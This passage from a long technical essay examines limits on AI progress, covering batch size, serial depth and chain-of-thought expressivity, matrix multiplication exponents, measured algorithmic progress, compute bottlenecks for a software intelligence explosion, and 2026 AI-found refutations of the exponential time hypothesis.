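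Later experiments also give reasons to expect larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical size grows mainly with the amount of training text and hardly at all with model size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law, in the version that *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses, would give a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens for that run. However, these runs were small and used a different training method.

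A developer can also start with small batches and enlarge them during training, because the critical batch size grows as training proceeds. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model this way in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* and reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, where batches grow much faster than the number of layers, the ceiling rises to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. The ceiling of 2 × 10^31 FLOP therefore depends on the present way of training. Methods such as DiLoCo let distant groups of chips exchange data less often, but each group still makes its own updates in order.

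### Problems that seem to need many steps in a row

With training, a better algorithm might shorten the chain of steps. For some problems, theorists suspect that no algorithm can shorten it by much.

Half a billion processors can add a billion numbers in 30 rounds, instead of adding them one after another. In the first round each processor adds one pair, in the second half as many processors add the results in pairs, and so on until only the total remains. Theorists call a problem efficiently parallel if a number of processors polynomial in the size of the input can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size.

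The standard example of a problem that seems hard to speed up by adding processors is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output bit of a circuit of logic gates, given its wiring diagram and input bits. Suppose the circuit has 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, and each gate takes its inputs from the layer before. With 1,000 processors, a machine can evaluate a whole layer at once, but it still needs 1,000 rounds. To start on the second half early, it would have to prepare for every possible output of the first half. If only ten wires connected the halves, there would be 1,024 possibilities, which a large machine could handle, but 1,000 wires give 2^1000 possibilities, which is too many for any machine.

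Any computation that takes polynomial time can be expressed as a circuit of polynomial size. An efficient parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Problems in P with this property are called P-complete.

Most theorists believe that some problems in P cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, but this is unproven. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) has to assume this. The paper calls such problems inherently serial and argues that many practical problems are of this kind. One example is predicting how colliding objects move, because one can in principle build a computer out of billiard balls that bounce off each other and the walls. A general method for jumping ahead to the balls' final positions would also jump ahead in whatever computation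 they were carrying out.

This argument concerns the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For example, astronomers can calculate where a single planet will be in a thousand years without following every orbit, even though there may be no such shortcut for predicting the motion of billiard balls in general.

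### What reasoning tokens add

A transformer performs a fixed number of serial steps for each token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, and a prompt passes through them once, regardless of its length, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Each layer can use only the results of lower layers, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom one only if the model outputs it as a token and then processes that token as input. A thousand tokens of written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, therefore allow up to 80,000 layers to run in sequence.

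*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a standard transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, some of which may take a majority vote of their inputs. The paper argues that any network designed for massively parallel training will probably have similar limits.

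Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written reasoning adds to what a transformer can compute. In this table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems solvable with working memory proportional to log *n* |
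| Proportional to *n* | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once, and some others |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer can therefore solve the circuit value problem with reasoning of polynomial length. The proof shows how *t* reasoning tokens can reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, then retrieves what the machine last wrote there.

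Attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 steps and as 0.15 after 20, which makes them hard to match. Merrill and Sabharwal rescale both values into the same vector, so the transformer can match them exactly.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. It also assumes a slightly idealised transformer, whose numerical precision increases with the length of the text. A polynomial number of tokens can still be far too many to write.

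The limit on transformers that answer at once can also matter less than it seems, because it applies when inputs grow indefinitely but the number of layers stays fixed. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping them, and the model must work out where each one ends up. If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every number of swaps. But a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 30 for a billion. A model with 80 layers could in principle do this without writing out intermediate steps. It could not evaluate the 1,000-layer circuit this way, because no similar shortcut is known.

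### Is depth what matters in practice?

Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, in which one long chain of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment they cite, a network with 8 layers learned to control a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide, although the wide network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

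Both results fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. Voting is only one way to use parallel computation, and a weak one if most attempts make the same mistake. A longer chain also lets a model notice and correct its errors, which could help even on a problem that needs few sequential steps. School mathematics problems usually need only a few such steps, far fewer than the number of layers in a large model. The proof that such problems are inherently serial applies only as they grow without limit.

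Liu and colleagues also prove that a well-trained diffusion model whose network has a fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, even though it can run any number of refinement rounds in order. The model gets close to its final answer after a few rounds, and the rest make only small changes. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model for text predicted about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The theorem does not cover models whose answers become longer as the problem grows, so a diffusion model that writes out its reasoning might escape the limit.

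Another way to add depth is to send each token through the same layers several times, which is called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Two passes through 80 layers give 160 sequential steps with no added parameters. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, describes reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way and the worry that its reasoning would be harder to follow. If the number of passes is fixed, a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps is still limited to TC⁰, but it can solve problems that need somewhat more sequential steps.

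According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that leading models, including Astra, have at most twice the computational depth of GPT-4, from 2023. If so, most of the serial depth models have gained since then comes from longer chains of thought.

*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Loops might explain this, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks it more likely that a stronger model has fewer mistakes to correct. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, needs 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well.

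### With unlimited parallel hardware

If a machine had unlimited memory, instant communication and any number of processors, each as fast as today's, the network's part of the 9-microsecond delay in training would disappear. Each multiplication would still take about 4.5 microseconds to start and finish, so the ceiling for a three-month run would rise only fourfold, to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP.

The same delay limits how fast a single copy of a model can reason. With two multiplications in each of 80 layers, a token takes at least 0.7 milliseconds, so the model could write at most about 83,000 tokens in a minute. An H100 with unlimited bandwidth could do the arithmetic for 166,000 tokens in a minute, but the model could not write that many unless the delay per multiplication also fell. Much shorter delays are physically possible, since light travels more than a kilometre in 4.5 microseconds,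 the delay for each multiplication.

An unlimited number of processors could get around serial depth. A machine could evaluate a circuit of 300 gates by giving each processor a different guess at all 300 outputs. The processors would simultaneously check whether each guessed output is correct for that gate's inputs, and exactly one guess would pass. But this would require 2^300 processors, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One ordinary processor could evaluate the 300 gates in order in less than a microsecond.

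## Algorithms and how far they replace computation

An engineer who knew no way to evaluate the 300-gate circuit except by guessing every output would conclude that no machine could ever do it. This limit would be algorithmic, because the hardware is good enough but nobody has the right method.

Testing for an algorithmic limit is hard because it requires a better method, which someone must first find. Researchers can instead prove a lower bound on the computation required, which shows the most that any future method could save, or measure how much computation new methods have saved in the past.

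### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication. The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries. The schoolbook method computes each entry by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. This takes *n* multiplications per entry, or *n*³ in total.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight block multiplications. Strassen's method needs only seven, though it uses more additions. The blocks can then be multiplied the same way. For matrices 1,024 wide, ten rounds of halving reduce the blocks to single numbers, and the method uses 7^10 multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. For matrices *n* wide,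 the number of multiplications grows as *n*^2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n* that the operation count for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices can approach. It is at least 2, because any method must produce *n*² numbers. By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Several mathematicians reproduced or extended it within weeks, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, showing that no lower exponent is possible.

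This table gives the number of operations for matrices 10,000 wide, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

The November proof works by contradiction. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress a network of small operations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would shrink the network below the minimum size set by another theorem, which OpenAI released the same day.

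The theorem also shows that, for *n* × *n* matrices, any method it covers needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For matrices 10,000 wide, that is 500 million. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications, so no method the theorem covers can reduce that number by more than a factor of 2,000.

The theorem covers fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that give the exact product for every pair of matrices. The computer-checked version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this doesn't change the exponent in the most important cases. The theorem does not cover programs that work directly on the bits of the numbers, give approximate answers or take advantage of special matrices, such as ones that are mostly zeros. It also puts no limit on how much computation a neural network needs, because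 developers can design networks that multiply less, such as mixtures of experts.

Lower bounds of this strength were almost unknown before 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected proving an exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in the field. He also reports a similar result from the same evening about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* measurements. OpenAI proved that the minimum is close to *N* times the square root of log *N*. For a billion measurements, that is between 5 and 6 operations per measurement instead of about 30, again ignoring constants.

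### Exponents and real chips

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger, so it can be misleading for matrices of ordinary size. Suppose a method takes a million times *n*^2.25 operations. It beats the schoolbook method only when *n*^0.75 is more than a million, so the matrices must be more than 100 million numbers wide. At 2 bytes per number, a single matrix of that size would fill the memory of 250,000 H100 chips.

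Strassen's method has a much smaller constant, but it moves more data than the schoolbook method. Multiplying two matrices 8,192 wide with the schoolbook method takes 1.1 trillion FLOP, or about 1.1 milliseconds on an H100. One round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, which saves about 0.14 milliseconds, but it also requires 18 additions of blocks 4,096 wide. If the chip reads both blocks from memory for each addition and writes the result back, it moves 1.8 gigabytes, which takes 0.54 milliseconds. Strassen's method is then slower overall. It would be faster only for matrices more than about 32,000 wide, unless a programmer combined the additions with other steps.

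Improvements that help on real chips are often much smaller. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose algorithmic discoveries reduced a language model's training time by 1%.

### Old notes and new models

An October 2026 experiment compared the value of an idea with the value of computing power on two standard problems. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about *n*³/6 steps, and a simple method that sorts the list first takes about *n*². The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map of *n* towns, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps.

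For decades nobody found a method with a lower exponent for either problem. Many theorists assumed none existed and used that assumption to prove conditional lower bounds for other problems. In October an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for both.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote up the proof with a colleague and recognised the approach as one she had thought of in 2019. It requires a suitable tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that here describes a kind of multiplication. She and her student Shyan Akmal had tried several tensors without success, and Akmal's notes had gone unused since March 2023. The Anthropic model used the same approach with a tensor from a 1982 paper by Coppersmith.

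Vassilevska Williams wanted to know whether the notes and a public model would have been enough. She gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 the notes, Coppersmith's paper and a 2019 paper that proposed some related conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. Each model had one run:

| Task | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the related conjectures | 19 min 44 s | 27 min 1 s |
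| Find a faster algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks | 30 min 44 s | about 45 min |
| Conclude that 3SUM and APSP have faster algorithms | about 10 min | about 10 min |

The third task was not strictly necessary, because theorists already knew how to turn a solution to the triangle problem into solutions to 3SUM and APSP. Both models got it right, but their answers were hedged because the conclusion seemed so unlikely.

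She then repeated the first task without the notes. Each model had three tries, and all six failed. In one, Fable 5.1 wrote that it did not think this route led to a refutation.

The models and hardware were the same with and without the notes, so the missing idea was the binding limit in the six failed runs. But the test was very small. If the notes made no difference, the two successes would still have fallen on the two runs with notes one time in 28. A model that could solve the task without notes 30% of the time would fail six times in a row about 12% of the time. Vassilevska Williams also knew the answer when she chose the papers and wrote the prompts. She points out that the prompts contained nothing beyond her group's notes and a paper the group already knew. But a researcher in 2023 would have had to pick that paper from many others.

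The test also doesn't show how much computing the notes saved. The internal Anthropic model apparently reached the same approach without the notes, so a stronger model or a longer search can replace them. To measure the saving, someone would have to give the public models ten or a hundred times as many tries without the notes and see when they start to succeed.

### Measuring progress in language models

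Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a good language model. Researchers instead compare methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP and a new one needs 10^21, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used for training grew by a factor of about 10 million and contributed more to the improvement.

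These results came from models that differed in many ways at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular inventions to find out which were responsible. Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested inventions together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the gains overlap. Even with generous estimates for inventions the researchers did not test, such as mixtures of experts and better data, the total reduction at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

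Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the missing progress to gains that grow with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which takes little training, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. At the scale of 2017 training runs, the factor was about 77.

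They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Together these reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or almost 12 halvings, more than 10 of which came from transformers and the Chinchilla rule. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law predicts for ten years.

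The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at 10^16 FLOP, about a million times below the scale to which they are extrapolated. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which few people have attempted at scale. The general finding is easier to accept than the exact figure of 352, because the gap widened within the tested range.

If gains grow with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and invents nothing new. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing. But its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

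Many estimates of algorithmic progress also include better data, although it changes the information a model receives as well as the method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and method by training models with every combination of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten sets of test questions because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the newer recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The data gains may be smaller for large models, which can learn from text of mixed quality.

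Patel and Han don't conclude that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it kept training stable as models grew and let developers spread a run over more chips. Such work may not reduce the FLOP needed at a given scale, but may still allow a company to use a hundred times more FLOP. In that case algorithms don't replace computation, because a company gains from them only if it buys more hardware.

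### The loss data of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes a model's loss after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, as a common measure of progress. It gives this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. Outsiders had not had these figures before.

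According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. OpenAI uses natural logarithms, so these figures are about 0.69 times the loss in bits. They correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

The fall was uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-4 to the model with the mathematics results would have taken almost seven years.

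These figures do not show whether algorithms or computing power caused the change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. With that chart, one could calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach each new loss. The test sample is all code, so training on more code could also lower the loss without any better method.

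The acceleration may have more mundane explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, a model from about March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research, and OpenAI could quickly train larger models because it had spare computing power. Much of the acceleration would then be a one-time catch-up. gw offers this as the default explanation, which others should have to improve on, and not as established fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the figures. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

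Loss after pretraining also leaves out everything that happens later. The most important later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and listed this omission among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability.

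OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became much better at mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a gain that pretraining loss would not show at all. However, reasoning requires more compute for each answer.

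The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but broader measures of capability stayed on their earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional tokens when they answer. If it is right, no single figure can fully capture algorithmic progress, because a model can improve at predicting text without improving equally at using a long chain of reasoning.

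### Does finding better algorithms take more compute?

A proof is enough to show that a new algorithm for 3SUM works, but researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. They therefore need compute as well as ideas, and experiments might still slow progress even if AI models supplied unlimited ideas.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses

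*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is the amount of thinking by people or AI models, γ is the weight of compute, *F* is effective research effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between *K* and *L*. When σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and all three quantities start at 1. AI models then increase the amount of thinking, while compute stays the same. Research effort rises by these factors:

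| σ | 100 times as much thinking | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, the first hundredfold increase brings almost all the possible benefit, but if σ is 2.58, compute for experiments hardly matters in the long run.

The paper estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their use of compute per researcher between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The estimate is 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

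A second version of the model gives the opposite answer. It measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if researchers could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

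Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Figures for research compute were not available, so the paper assumes that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption is especially damaging for the second version, because it fixes the ratio that determines the number of large experiments. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

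The difference matters for whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone would already cause an explosion. The paper describes this as implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

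Two papers from 2026 address the question, but neither settles it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a σ below 1 between different research tasks and explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for such a shortage, which would weaken the effect of better AI on research. The σ values in these models are not interchangeable, because they measure substitution between different things.

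The results on scale support the best argument that compute limits research. If the most valuable inventions show little benefit in small tests, researchers need large tests to recognise them. Suppose a company's research compute is a third of what its largest training run takes. It can't run even one experiment at full scale, but it can run 333 that each use a thousandth as much compute, and a million AI researchers would have to share them. More efficient training would not allow more experiments, because the company would also use the efficiency to train a stronger leading model, and the experiments would have to scale up with it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers who could only run small tests would reject them.

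Better researchers, however, can get more out of each experiment. They can discard bad ideas before testing them, design tests that answer several questions and learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If predictions from a thousandth of full scale become reliable, 333 experiments may be plenty, and if a millionth becomes sufficient, the same compute is enough for 333,000. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that improvements in data are well suited to automated research, because an AI can filter the text in many ways, train a model on each version and compare the results.

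Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, answers the argument from scale more directly. He accepts that past gains partly reflect growth in compute, which would stop if the number of chips were fixed. But the size of this effect depends on how companies measure progress. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is a factor of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

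In this example, about three quarters of the progress, counted in doublings, remains when compute stays fixed. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across a decade in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so their result can be correct for that period but provide little evidence about a single year at one company.

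Davidson's reply deals well with how to measure algorithmic gains but less well with how they are discovered. The researchers who found the 2026 methods had a year of growing compute for their experiments, and training a smaller model afterwards does not remove that advantage. Companies could provide evidence on both points by publishing the gain at constant compute and the amount of compute they spent on research. If the measured gain were 3.3 and the gain at constant compute only 1.2, larger training runs would account for most of the apparent improvement in algorithms.

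## Intractable and uncomputable problems

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by factors of thousands. For some problems, even a reduction that large hardly matters, because the compute required by every known method multiplies each time the problem gets slightly larger. Other problems are uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve them, however fast the computer.

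### Doubling the hardware

Suppose a control panel has *n* on/off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. If each rule mentions at most three switches, computer scientists call the problem 3-SAT, where SAT is short for "satisfiability". They call the switches variables, the rules clauses and the list a formula. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, including parts of chip design and scheduling.

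A set of *n* on/off switches has 2^*n* settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Exhaustive search tries them all, so doubling the hardware lets it handle only one more switch in the same time. A machine that checks a billion billion settings a second can get through every setting of 84 switches in a year, and a million such machines could manage 104 switches.

Monien and Speckenmeyer published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT in 1985, but its running time still grows exponentially, roughly as 1.618^*n* (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). With it, the single machine could handle about 120 switches in a year, and doubling the hardware would still add fewer than two.

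Physics also limits exhaustive search. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, enough to erase about 2^181 bits. If a search erases one bit for every setting it tries, a year of the Sun's entire output is enough to try every setting of about 181 switches. Cooling the machine to 3 degrees above absolute zero would add about seven switches, and ten billion years of sunlight would add another 33.

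The main objection is that Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation reversibly by recording every step, copying out the answer, then running backwards to clear the record. In principle, such a machine could use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough. A machine with unlimited empty memory could also avoid erasing by always writing in a fresh place. But neither machine would need fewer steps, and trying 2^181 settings at a billion billion per second would still take about 10^29 years.

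Extra memory reduces the number of steps for some exponential problems. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. Trying every selection takes 2^*n* steps. Horowitz and Sahni (1974) split the numbers into two halves, listed all the sums that each half can produce, and looked for a pair of sums, one from each list, that adds up to the target. For 100 numbers, each list has about 10^15 entries, compared with about 10^30 selections, so a large enough memory makes the problem manageable. For 200 numbers, each list has about 10^30 entries, and writing one out takes about as long as trying every selection of 100 numbers.

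### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some number *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. If this exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, a better algorithm might let us add five variables, or fifty, each time we double the hardware, but the number added per doubling would have a fixed maximum that no algorithm could exceed.

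The strong version, SETH, concerns *k*-SAT, where clauses have up to *k* variables. The advantage of known methods over exhaustive search shrinks as clauses get longer. According to SETH, this is unavoidable: for any ε above zero, there is some clause length *k* for which no algorithm can solve *k*-SAT on *n* variables in 2^((1 − ε)*n*) steps.

Theorists used both hypotheses to prove conditional lower bounds, which hold only if an unproved assumption is true. They showed that a fast algorithm for some other problem would give a fast algorithm for SAT, so if the hypothesis is true, the other problem has no fast algorithm. The literature contains hundreds of these proofs, perhaps thousands. The theorist Lance Fortnow admitted in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be sure of assumptions such as SETH, but he thought computer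 scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

AI models disproved both in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens without human input. OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October, and the company announced the result on 26 October. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams to lead the checking and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis the result claimed to disprove. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Both companies also checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

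OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(*C n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, √log *n* outgrows log log *n*, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0, which refutes ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the bound holds for every fixed clause length, so SETH is false too, and that the algorithm also counts the variable settings that satisfy the formula.

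*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method. If 100 switches fell into two groups of 50 and no rule involved switches from both groups, a program could count the settings of each group that satisfy its rules and multiply the two counts. It would have to try 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm changes the formula until it splits, then works out the original formula's count.

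Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules, but the formula doesn't split into independent parts, because both rules involve switch 2. Suppose a blend replaces switch 2 in the second rule: (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. At *T* = 0 the formula is unchanged. At *T* = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the formula splits. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 satisfy the first rule and one setting of switch 3 satisfies the second, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the same calculation gives 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. Given the line's height and slope at *T* = 1, a program can extend it back to *T* = 0 to get the answer, 5.

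A larger formula gives a curve instead of a line, so the program needs the curve's height and slope, and how fast the slope changes, at several values of *T*. The slopes take a lot of computation because they still depend on both groups at once. Smaller groups are quicker to count, but more information has to pass between them. Most of OpenAI's proof shows how to balance these demands so that the total work stays far below 2^*n* for very large *n*.

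Simpler proofs followed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in late November. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

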